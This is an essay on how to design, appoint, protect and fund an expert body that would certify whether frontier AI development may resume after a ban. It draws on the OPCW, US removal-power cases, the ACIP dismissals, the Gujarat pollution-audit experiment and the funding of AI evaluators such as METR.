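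The best argument for appointing partisans is that their votes can be more informative, provided they sometimes change their minds. Suppose a well-known sceptic would support a weak case 5% of the time and a strong case 40% of the time. Her vote to certify would be eight times as likely if the case were strong. If a neutral member would support a weak case 40% of the time and a strong case 60% of the time, that member's vote to certify would be only 1.5 times as likely if the case were strong. Governments and the public would have good reason to take notice if a prominent critic of AI companies voted to let them resume, or if a former lab scientist voted against it. Partisans also know which weaknesses to look for in the other side's evidence.

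Neutral members are also difficult to identify, because people who have thought hard about superintelligence usually have an opinion on it. A candidate with no published views may be open-minded or may have kept her views private. Outsiders can at least compare declared partisans' votes with their stated positions.

A partisan's vote is informative only if evidence can change it. The statement each candidate writes before appointment would help the body check this. A sceptic who has sincerely written down what would convince her could be one of the most useful members. The body should therefore give votes to open-minded people with no disqualifying ties, and include similar numbers who lean for and against resumption. Organisations could send non-voting representatives, as industry does at the FDA, to question witnesses and publish objections.

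Even non-voting seats require a choice of representative, because AI developers do not all want the same outcome, and neither do safety organisations. Rotating these seats among organisations would be fairer than assigning them permanently.

### Staggered terms

All 40 terms on the UN panel run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The European Commission likewise filled all 60 seats on the EU panel for two years, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (June 2026). Each appointer can therefore replace its whole panel at once. If a certifying body's terms also ended together, a government that disliked its direction could replace every member if it was in office at that time.

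Staggered terms spread appointments out. If terms last *T* years and are evenly staggered, 1/*T* of the seats become vacant each year, so a government in office for *G* years fills a share of *G*/*T*, up to the whole panel. A four-year government would fill two-thirds of the seats if terms last six years and one-third if they last twelve. At the NRC, where terms last five years, a president can fill four of the five seats in four years, though the party limit restricts the choice.

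An 11-year term would suit an 11-seat body because one seat would open each year. A government would need six years to appoint a majority and eight years to appoint the eight members needed to certify. Delaying a vote in the hope of more favorable members would also be less attractive, since a year's delay would change only one seat.

The formula assumes nobody leaves early. Suppose each member has a 5% chance of resigning or dying in any year. Over four years, four of the 11 terms would end on schedule, and each of the other seven seats would have about a 19% chance of an early vacancy (1 − 0.95^4). That adds 1.3 vacancies on average, so a government would fill about 5.3 of the 11 seats rather than four.

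At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a replacement serves only the rest of the departing member's term. This keeps the terms staggered, but the sitting president still chooses the replacement. The certifying body could promote one of its alternates instead, so that a resignation wouldn't give the current government an extra appointment.

Staggering also doesn't help with the founding appointments, because whoever sets up the body fills every seat. The first five NRC commissioners had terms of one to five years, and the president decided who got which term. Under a similar arrangement with 11 seats, seven founding members would still be serving after four years. The governments that create the certifying body would have just agreed to a ban, so they might favour people who strongly support it. A random draw would help most with the founding panel, both for choosing members and for assigning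 their terms.

### Renewal and experience

A member who wants another term has a reason to please whoever decides on renewal. Suppose an EU panel member's two-year term is about to end while she is writing an opinion that the Commission won't like. The Commission may have no intention of punishing her, but she can't be sure of that. If she couldn't serve again, she wouldn't have to worry about renewal, though she might still hope for a different job from the same people.

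Members who cannot be reappointed have less time to gain experience, but a longer term can offset this. With evenly staggered terms, the average member has served half a term, so six-year terms give an average of three years' experience. If every member served a second six-year term, the average would rise to six years. A single twelve-year term gives the same average without a renewal decision. Judges of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court serve a single term of up to twelve years.

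| Length of single term | Seats a four-year government fills | Seats an eight-year government fills | Average experience | Members an 11-seat panel needs over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 100% | 100% | 1 year | 176 |
| 6 years | 67% | 100% | 3 years | 66 |
| 12 years | 33% | 67% | 6 years | about 39 |
| 18 years | 22% | 44% | 9 years | about 29 |

Long terms also have drawbacks. A poor appointment lasts longer, and fewer mid-career researchers will give up twelve years for a job they can't hold again. Members' knowledge also goes out of date. A member appointed to a twelve-year term in 2014 would have started before researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and would have kept voting until 2026. A ban on AI development might slow such changes, but members would still need regular training and up-to-date staff.

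A random draw would make renewal less of a problem. If former members could put their names back into the pool after a break, nobody would decide whether they returned, so they would have nobody to please. The same rule would help founding members whose terms lasted only a year or two.

### The seven-year limit on chemical weapons inspectors

In 1999, the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the treaty banning those weapons, decided that it should be a "non-career organisation" whose staff serve no more than seven years. According to the OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023), the limit covers nearly all professional staff except those in language services. It doesn't apply to the governments on the organisation's council, so its lessons apply mainly to the certifying body's technical staff.

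The states started making exceptions almost immediately. The OPCW (2003) set average turnover at one-seventh of the staff each year but let the director-general extend contracts temporarily, provided that nobody stayed beyond the limit after 2009. In 2011 the states moved that deadline to April 2016 for some verification and inspection work, calling this "a one-time measure" (OPCW). In 2014 they allowed former inspectors to be rehired, and they have renewed that permission four times.

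The limit removed 35 inspectors in 2023, including 21 team leaders, according to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2022) had predicted a shortage of experienced inspectors in 2023 and 2024, partly because the pandemic had reduced inspections and left newer staff with too little practice for promotion. The 2023 departures may also have resulted from an earlier wave in 2016, when the extensions ended, because inspectors hired then would have reached their own limit in 2023.

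The states then loosened the limit further. The OPCW (2023) acknowledged that the limit might make it harder for the organisation to do its job well, and let the director-general keep up to ten people for up to three extra years. The OPCW (2025) made up to 20 positions available to former staff, who can serve a second seven years, normally after at least three years away. Rehired inspectors, who return for up to three years under the separate permission, can fill no more than 20% of inspector posts.

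Some states opposed general rehiring in 2023 because it could further disadvantage regions with few nationals on the staff. The objection has some merit, since each departure opens a post to someone from an underrepresented country. A certifying body would need to be just as open to people from such countries if governments outside the United States and China were to trust it.

These decisions record departures and the states' worries about them, but don't measure whether inspections got worse. The pandemic also makes it hard to separate the effects of the limit from those of missed training. Still, the states that adopted the limit have repeatedly made exceptions for their most experienced inspectors, which suggests they found seven years too short for specialised work.

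The certifying body could rotate its voting members more strictly than its staff. But staff who stayed indefinitely might come to know so much more than the members that they controlled the decision in practice. Limiting senior technical staff to about 15 years and spreading their hiring evenly over time would preserve experience without creating permanent experts whom no member could challenge.

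### If the ban lasts for decades

A 30-year ban would outlast the careers of most people who understood advanced AI when it began. A researcher who was 35 at the start would be 65 at the end, and the ban would have stopped younger people from gaining the same experience. A panel would need about 39 members over the 30 years if each served a single twelve-year term, but 176 if terms lasted two years, so short terms could exhaust the supply of qualified people.

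The body would have to train its members' successors. The OPCW's member states have asked it to run courses for potential inspectors, have experienced inspectors mentor others, and record what they know in technical databases. The certifying body could pay for secure research on existing models and for doctoral students, provided that it also funded university researchers who disagreed with its methods. Otherwise, its future candidates would all have learned the subject from the people they were replacing.

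Long bans could also change what counts as neutral. Members appointed thirty years into a ban might never have known a time when companies could freely train AI, and might see the ban as normal. Others might see it as a relic of an old scare. The body should therefore compare the views in its pool every few years with those of outside researchers, in countries and fields that don't depend on the body for money or jobs.

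## What protects members from dismissal and political pressure?

Staggered terms limit how many members a government can appoint, but only if it can't dismiss the others. An official who serves "at will" can be dismissed for any reason or none. If the government can remove her only "for cause", it needs a ground listed in the law. For the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the statute lists "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

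Protection from dismissal without cause matters more than the method of appointment, because someone who can dismiss a member at will can influence every vote she casts, whereas an appointer influences her only once. Suppose a government appoints a researcher it expects to support ending the ban, and after three years of studying the evidence she concludes that the conditions aren't met. If the government can dismiss her only for cause, it has to accept her vote. Otherwise, she knows that she could lose the post over her vote, even if no minister ever mentions it, and the government can replace her before she votes. A government that wanted to prolong the ban could do the same to a member who decided that development was safe.

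### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

For 90 years, American law let Congress protect the members of regulatory commissions in this way. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that the president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, because he must be able to remove the people who execute the laws for him. The Court made an exception in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without giving a cause, and after Humphrey died his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Court unanimously sided with the estate, reasoning that the FTC's powers were "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive. Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protections.

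The Court later refused to extend the exception. In 2010 it struck down a double layer of protection from dismissal at the board that oversees company auditors, and in 2020 it struck down the protection for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's single director.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The majority held that the FTC's for-cause protection violates the separation of powers, because the president must be able to dismiss at will anyone who exercises executive power on his behalf. It counted writing binding rules, deciding cases within the agency and suing companies as executive power, and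 overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that an agency's other safeguards are much weaker without removal protection. A president can get around a party limit by dismissing every commissioner from the other party, and can cut any fixed term short. She expected the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to be among the agencies that would lose their independence. Its party limit and staggered terms had looked like useful models for the certifying body.

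Trump had already dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. Hanson was a Democrat whose term ran until 2029, and Trump gave no cause, although the NRC's statute listed the same three grounds for removal as the FTC's. Members of at least eight independent agencies challenged their removal in court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. After *Slaughter*, a dismissed NRC commissioner would have little chance of winning such a case. The NRC's decisions about whether nuclear plants are safe enough to operate are probably the closest American equivalent to certifying that AI development may resume.

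### What the ruling means for a US certifying body

A panel that could end a legal ban by its own vote would almost certainly be exercising executive power, since it would be making binding decisions about private companies under a statute. The president could therefore dismiss all 11 members just before the vote.

Congress could also create such a panel by accident. When the Court finds a removal protection unconstitutional, it usually strikes out that provision and leaves the rest of the statute in force. A law giving 11 protected experts the power to end the ban could therefore leave that power with 11 people the president could fire at will. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in his concurrence that the broad powers of formerly independent agencies have "just been reassigned to the President". The body's founding law should specify what happens if its members lose their protection. For example,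 the power to certify could lapse, so that only a new act of Congress could end the ban.

The Court left some room for other designs.

| Design | Could members have for-cause protection? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Agency that ends the ban by its own vote | No | The president could replace the panel before a vote |
| Body that reports to Congress, which then votes on the ban | Probably, because Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions" | Congress could ignore the finding, and the president could veto the bill |
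| Specialised court, like the Tax Court | Unsettled, because the Court left such courts for another case | Judges would need experts to explain the evidence |
| Agency modelled on the Federal Reserve | Unlikely, because the possible exception rests on the history of the first national banks | AI regulation has no such history |

Reporting to Congress looks the most promising of the four designs. The Government Accountability Office already works this way, and its head serves a single 15-year term that only Congress can end early. A president couldn't end the ban by replacing the panel. But ending it would need a majority in both chambers and usually the president's signature, so this design makes it more likely that the ban lasts too long. The majority in *Slaughter* also argued that protecting officials from the president tends to make them more dependent on Congress, and members would have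 to watch for pressure from congressional committees instead.

Protection for the body's staff is less certain. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that the ruling doesn't directly address lower-ranking officers or civil servants but opens the way for arguments that the president can remove them too. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the ruling's language was exceptionally broad. If a president could dismiss the analysts who test the developers' evidence, he could influence the members without removing any of them.

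### How a health secretary replaced a whole panel

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a panel of outside experts, advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on who should receive which vaccines. Most private health insurers have to cover the vaccines it recommends. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had spent years campaigning against vaccines, dismissed all 17 members, citing their financial ties to drug companies.

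The available data don't support a claim that broad. A study by Genevieve Kanter and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in August 2025, found that about 43% of ACIP members reported a conflict in 2000, but only about 5% did in 2024, or roughly one person on a panel of 17. These figures rely on members' own reports and may miss some ties, but an official who doubted the reports could have investigated individual members.

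Kennedy's supporters also objected to the former members' opinions, not just their finances. *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, a defence of the dismissals by Siri, a lawyer, describes the members as "almost singularly focused on vaccine promotion", with little regard for safety. A written rule would have forced Kennedy to say which objection he was relying on and to show that it applied to each member.

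Critics then questioned the replacements' interests. Two of the first appointees, Robert Malone and the biostatistician Martin Kulldorff, had worked as expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck, according to press reports. The FDA asks its own advisers about such work on its disclosure form. A rule that treated drug company fees as a conflict but ignored fees from people suing drug companies would favour the companies' opponents.

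In July 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued over changes to COVID-19 vaccine recommendations. They later extended the case to the new panel and to the childhood vaccine schedule, which the CDC had cut from 17 routinely covered diseases to 11 in January 2026 without consulting ACIP. The Academy's *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026) reports that on 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy of the federal district court in Massachusetts suspended the new schedule, 13 of Kennedy's appointments and every vote those members had taken.

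*A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health* (Your Local Epidemiologist, 2026), a newsletter that welcomed the decision, summarises the judge's reasons. Only about six of the 15 members had meaningful expertise in vaccines, and the department had replaced the old panel in about two days without its normal vetting. The judge concluded that the panel probably did not meet the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirement to be "fairly balanced". Retsef Levi, one of the suspended members, questioned whether a judge was qualified to assess the members' expertise.

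The government appealed. At a hearing in Boston on 6 October 2026, its lawyer argued that the order was preventing the panel from meeting because a court might also block any new appointments (Raymond 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). The judges seemed unsure of the order's legal basis, and one said he couldn't tell what authority it rested on (Law360, *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*). They had not ruled by the end of October. The health department was seeking nominations for new members, but the panel had not met since December 2025, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* (2026) in The Defender, which belongs to Children's Health Defense, a group Kennedy used to chair.

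The plaintiffs also faced accusations of conflict of interest. A lawyer for Children's Health Defense called the American Academy of Pediatrics "deeply conflicted", and The Defender's *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers* reports that the academy receives money from Pfizer, Moderna, Merck and Sanofi. That funding is worth disclosing, but it doesn't determine whether Kennedy's appointments were lawful.

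The lawsuit also didn't bring back the 17 dismissed members, and the panel stopped working. In August 2026 the FDA approved a new Moderna flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over. If ACIP doesn't recommend it by the end of the year, insurers may not have to cover it until January 2029, according to IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* (2026). Experts cited in UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked* say Kennedy could have appointed a new panel through the proper procedure at any time, and Siri, who supports the dismissals, agrees.

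An AI certifying body would be open to the same tactic. If its law prohibited "conflicts of interest" without defining them, a president could dismiss everyone who had ever taken a grant from a safety funder in order to end the ban, or everyone who had ever worked for an AI company in order to prolong it. Prolonging the ban would be easier, because a government could empty the panel and appoint nobody, and the ban would stay in force with no panel to issue a certificate.

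### Rules for removing a member

The law should list and define the grounds for removal and require a separate finding about each member. Under such a rule, Kennedy would have had to identify a disqualifying interest for each of the 17 members he removed. The grounds should not include bias, although the FDA can remove an adviser for a demonstrated bias that interferes with her advice. An official with a stake in the outcome could find bias in almost any expert who disagreed with him. Outsiders should instead judge each member against the statement she wrote before her appointment about what evidence would change her mind.

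The Federal Reserve's statute has no such list. It lets the president remove governors "for cause" without defining the term. In August 2025 Trump said he was removing Governor Lisa Cook for cause, citing alleged false statements on mortgage documents from before she took office. Mueller's *Supreme Court says Trump can't fire Fed governor* (2026) describes the allegations as unproven and the case as part of a pressure campaign against the central bank. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court ruled five to four that Cook, whose term was due to run until 2038, could stay, because Trump hadn't given her enough notice or a chance to respond (Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook*, 2026). The majority upheld the Fed governors' for-cause protection (Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*,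 2026). But it chose not to define "cause" fully, which leaves room for another attempt (Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings*).

Omissions on disclosure forms could also serve as pretexts for dismissal. In 2009 the health department's inspector general reported that 97% of the disclosure forms the CDC had approved for its advisers in 2007 had at least one omission. The certifying body's forms would be longer, because they would cover siblings, close friends and unpaid posts as well as money. If any omission counted as cause, a hostile official could dismiss nearly any member. A member who makes an honest mistake should have to correct it and, if necessary, sell the asset or step aside from the matter. Removal should require proof that she knowingly hid a substantial interest, took a bribe, leaked secrets, stopped doing the work or could no longer do it.

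Someone other than the person seeking a member's dismissal should decide whether the proof is sufficient, perhaps the three retired judges who would rule on recusals. The member should get the allegations in writing, have a hearing and keep her seat until the judges decide. A deadline of perhaps 60 days would prevent a corrupt member from staying on by prolonging the case. She should keep her seat in the meantime because the certifying body could hold its most important vote before the case ends. In *Slaughter*, fifteen months passed between the dismissal and the final ruling.

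This safeguard would fail in a US agency with binding powers, because a president who can dismiss members at will doesn't need a tribunal's permission. Congress could perhaps still require the judges to publish their findings, so voters would know if a dismissal had no basis. The judges' independence would need protection too, since the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, is also on Sotomayor's list of agencies affected by the ruling.

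### Vacancies, lawsuits and threats

Dismissing a member is less useful to a government that can't choose her replacement. Suppose certification needs eight of 11 votes and only five members support it. A government that wants a certificate could dismiss three opponents and appoint three supporters. If alternates fill the seats instead, in an order drawn by lot, and each has an even chance of voting to certify, three dismissals would produce the certificate only one time in eight. The government could keep dismissing members until it got the votes, but a fourth or fifth dismissal would be hard to explain. Using alternates is a weaker protection against a government that wants to prolong the ban, because it could dismiss them as well. This is another reason to fill seats by a random draw once a deadline has passed.

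Governments can also put pressure on members without dismissing them. They can cut the body's budget, so fixed funding is important. They can also sue members, as can companies. A developer that expected to lose billions from a refusal could sue each member personally, and even a hopeless case would take up the member's time and money. The law should give members immunity for their official votes and statements, direct any challenge to the body itself, and pay for the members' defence. The immunity shouldn't cover bribery or deliberate leaks. It wouldn't have helped Cook, because the allegations against her concerned her private life before she took office.

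Harassment is harder to prevent. In August 2025 a gunman who blamed a COVID-19 vaccine for his poor health fired at the CDC's headquarters in Atlanta and killed a police officer. Members deciding on superintelligence might be harassed by people who believe that letting development resume would kill everyone, or by people who believe that a refusal is keeping a cure from their children. The body could pay for home security, publish members' interests without their addresses, and require developers and campaign groups to contact members only through its office.

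Secret ballots would protect members further, but they would protect bribed members as much as frightened ones, and they would stop outsiders from checking whether members with particular ties voted differently. It would be better to publish every member's vote and reasons at the same time, so that nobody could identify and threaten the last undecided member.

### What a treaty would add

If a treaty created the certifying body, no single government would have the legal power to dismiss its members. The treaty could also define the grounds for removal and provide an adjudicator, protections that a binding US agency can no longer offer. In *Slaughter*, the Court considered officials who exercise the American president's power, not members of an international body.

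Governments acting together can still remove an international official. In April 2002 the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) dismissed its first director-general, José Bustani, a year into his second term, after the United States campaigned for his removal. The vote was 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, so fewer than half of the states taking part supported it. An international tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but by then someone else had his job. A treaty for the certifying body should require a finding by the adjudicators before any vote on dismissal, and the vote should need the support of two-thirds of all member states, not just two-thirds of those voting.

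Pressure from a member's own government would remain the hardest to limit. The government might still control her passport, pension and job prospects at home, and it could prosecute her under its secrecy laws. In the 1990s, Malaysian companies sued Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who was the UN's expert on the independence of judges, in the country's courts over comments in a magazine interview. The International Court of Justice held in 1999 that he was immune, but only after years of litigation. The treaty should prohibit governments from instructing or recalling their nationals, and should extend members' immunity beyond the end of their terms. The body could also pay members' pensions and help them settle abroad if returning home became dangerous.

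Other governments could also put pressure on members. In June 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on four judges of the International Criminal Court, a court it has never joined. A state outside the AI treaty could do the same to members whose decision it disliked, and a state inside it could threaten to withdraw. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would initially put only two governments in charge, and such a treaty would protect members little more than a national law would.

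### Should elected leaders be able to dismiss the members?

All of these protections make it harder for voters to change a decision they dislike. The majority in *Slaughter* argued that when officials use power badly, the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". A president elected on a promise to end the ban might face 11 members chosen by his predecessors, and staggered terms would stop him from replacing most of them in his first term. *The Administrative State vs. The People's Mandate* (2026), published by Malone News, the outlet of one of Kennedy's appointees, similarly complained that the ACIP order had blocked reforms for which the administration had a clear mandate.

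Gorsuch adds in his concurrence that independent experts have never been as neutral as their defenders hoped. Humphrey was a former congressman, and Gorsuch suggests that he owed his post more to party loyalty and timber industry connections than to technical knowledge. If so, for-cause protection would have kept a partisan in office, and it could do the same on a certifying body whose founding members all supported the ban.

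Some opponents of the ACIP order accept expert advice but want officials to decide. Rick Jaffe, a lawyer for Children's Health Defense, points out in The Defender's *Children’s Health Defense Will Appeal Rulings in High-Profile Vaccine Lawsuit* (2026) that federal law limits advisory committees to advising and leaves policy to the president or another official. This argument is stronger for AI than for vaccines, because ending a ban would also involve political choices that governments should make themselves, such as how much risk to accept.

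Dismissing members is a poor way for voters to get control, because the changed decision still looks like an expert verdict. If a president replaced eight members and the new panel certified that superintelligence was safe, the public couldn't tell whether new evidence or the new members had changed the decision. Elected politicians should instead be able to overrule the body openly. Once the body had published its findings, the legislature could pass a law ending the ban despite a refusal, or extending it despite a certificate. The members would keep their seats, their assessment would stay on the record, and voters would know which politicians had disregarded it.

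## Who should pay for the body?

A government that can't dismiss the certifying body's members could still leave them without staff, computers or an office. An AI company could gain similar influence by supplying part of the body's income. Because the body might have to work for decades, it needs a source of money that no interested party can cut off. It should also be no better off if it certifies that AI development may resume than if it refuses.

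### How money influences judgement

The crudest way to bias an evaluator is to make its payment depend on the answer, and evaluators such as Apollo Research already refuse such payments. A flat fee can have a similar effect when the payer also decides who gets the next contract. Suppose an evaluator earns $500,000 for each yearly assessment of a developer, and a harsh report would lower its chance of being rehired from 90% to 50%. The harsh report would reduce its expected income next year by $200,000.

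Credit ratings provide some evidence that who pays a certifier can affect its judgments. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

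An evaluator that takes no fee may still depend on a developer for access. Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it at its own discretion. The founding law could guarantee the certifying body's access, but it could less easily protect the body's budget from cuts by the legislature.

Congress let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve so that lawmakers would not vote on its budget each year, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. In 2025 a Congress whose majority had long opposed the bureau cut the maximum it could draw by almost half. Members of a certifying body would know that an unpopular finding could lead to a similar cut, even if no politician threatened them.

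### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when auditors stop depending on the firms they audit comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit yearly audits. Certified private firms audited the plants in the experiment, visiting three times a year to measure air and water pollution. The plants chose and paid their auditors.

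Under the scheme's rules, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw a dishonest auditor's certificate. Even so, plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about $480 for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about $800 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

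Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random half of them followed new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit. The researchers had raised the money for the study.
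- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of those plants, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

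| Comparison with the colleges' rechecks | Plants that hired their own auditors | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Extra readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | about 5 percentage points |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings for airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |

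The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though some auditors still understated pollution. Several audit firms worked for both groups of plants at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so it is unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest firms.

The plants responded to the more accurate reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. (A standard deviation measures spread, and here it lets researchers combine different pollutants on one scale.) J-PAL, a research network to which all four economists belong, puts the fall at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The result depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and limiting the influence of the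 most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

Almost all the improvement came from cuts in water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because honest audits mattered mainly to plants that expected serious punishment. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

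### Which parts of the treatment worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four parts, because every plant under the new rules got all of them and the sample was too small to test each one alone. There is weaker evidence on two of them. Reported pollution had been falling at the plants under the new rules, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect if nothing else changed for those plants at the same time. At plants that hired their own auditors, auditors also reported more accurately if the colleges had recently rechecked one of their audits there, which suggests that rechecking helped. There is no comparable evidence on the separate effects of random assignment or the central pool.

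Duflo and colleagues argue that the four changes reinforce one another. Without rechecks, auditors could keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would still win business. Without a fair fee, a randomly assigned auditor couldn't afford to do the work. A certifying body that adopted only the cheapest of the four changes would have little reason to expect the same result.

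Under the original scheme, certification, rotation and the threat of expulsion did not produce honest reports while the plants chose and paid the auditors. Illinois has used a similar arrangement for AI. Under SB 315, large developers must "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes, so each will hire its own auditor. The few organisations able to audit an AI company may care more about their reputations than small Indian audit firms did. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in markets with few auditors, but they think recent American history shows that it isn't enough without a regulator.

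Gujarat made a version of the new system permanent in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, and according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, academic auditors recheck their work. The plants pay a fixed fee. The experiment did not test this version, because no plant paid into its pool. But it is reasonable to expect that a plant gets little influence by paying if it can't choose its auditor or change the price.

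The certifying body could use most of the Gujarat system for the outside laboratories that test developers' evidence. It could assign tests by lot, pay a set price, and have a second laboratory repeat one test in five without warning. The method won't work for the members' final vote, because nobody can go back two weeks later and measure whether superintelligence will be safe. Accuracy bonuses would be particularly unsuitable for members, because without that measurement, whoever judged their accuracy would end up rewarding agreement.

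### How AI evaluators are paid

CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes funding as one of the questions AI companies left unanswered when they promised to embed outside evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces who ran and funded 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and risks. The developers' own staff carried out 68% of the evaluations. The same few outside groups appear repeatedly, and some have funding from developers they help to evaluate. A small set of foundations, companies and governments supplies most of the funding.

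METR refuses payment from AI companies and is funded mainly by donations. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an appeal for funds that prioritizing independence and trustworthiness limits its funding options. According to METR's *Updates*, donors promised it $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which will pay for work such as risk assessments, tests of monitoring systems and investigations of AI incidents. Protos doubled this figure to get $142 million a year, but donors may promise less in the next six months, and some commitments may cover several years.

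Other groups, including Apollo Research, FAR.AI and Transluce, accept money from developers or their staff. On its *Support us* page, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists government agencies and large AI companies such as Google as partners. It prefers partners whose decisions will affect the course of AI. This preference helps make its work useful, but will often lead it to the companies with the most at stake.

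A cap like FAR.AI's, which limits developers' money to 10% of revenue, protects an organisation from losing most of its income at once. It protects less well against funders who share an interest. Ten developers that each supplied 5% of a certifying body's budget would together supply half of it, and all ten would probably want the ban to end.

### Donors who own AI shares

METR's critics say that refusing company money isn't enough if its donors own parts of the companies. The most prominent case is that of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who moved a stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, according to Forbes reports cited by Protos. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million that November and later put it at no more than 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth $7.7 billion. Kevin Bass alleges that this wealth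 supports METR through the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and through Coefficient Giving.

Moskovitz's reply that the shares bring him no personal benefit addresses only part of the concern, because a foundation that wants to give away more money also gains when the share price rises. If a critical METR report lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, a 0.8% stake would lose about $77 million, slightly more than METR raised in six months.

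Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, answered that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. METR doesn't name Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures among its supporters, though its list ends with "many others". The list includes the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that invested in Anthropic in 2025. METR's ban on gifts from employees of leading AI companies doesn't mention employees of those companies' investors.

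*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, describes how concern about AI drew the movement's members into AI companies, which made them rich, and how their donations now reach the organisations that evaluate those companies. Transluce, which got more than a third of its 2025 revenue from such donors, fits this description better than METR does.

Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in BP and Shell funded a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" that funded the oil industry's supposedly independent inspectors. He expects critics to reply that some billionaires have given their shares to charity and some former AI employees have sold theirs, but he still questions whether the public could trust such an arrangement.

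None of this shows that a donor has asked METR for a lenient report. In March 2026 METR announced that one of its researchers had found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring. This is some evidence of candour, although a company can benefit from a report of faults it can fix. A finding that Anthropic should stop training its models would be a much harder test of METR's candour.

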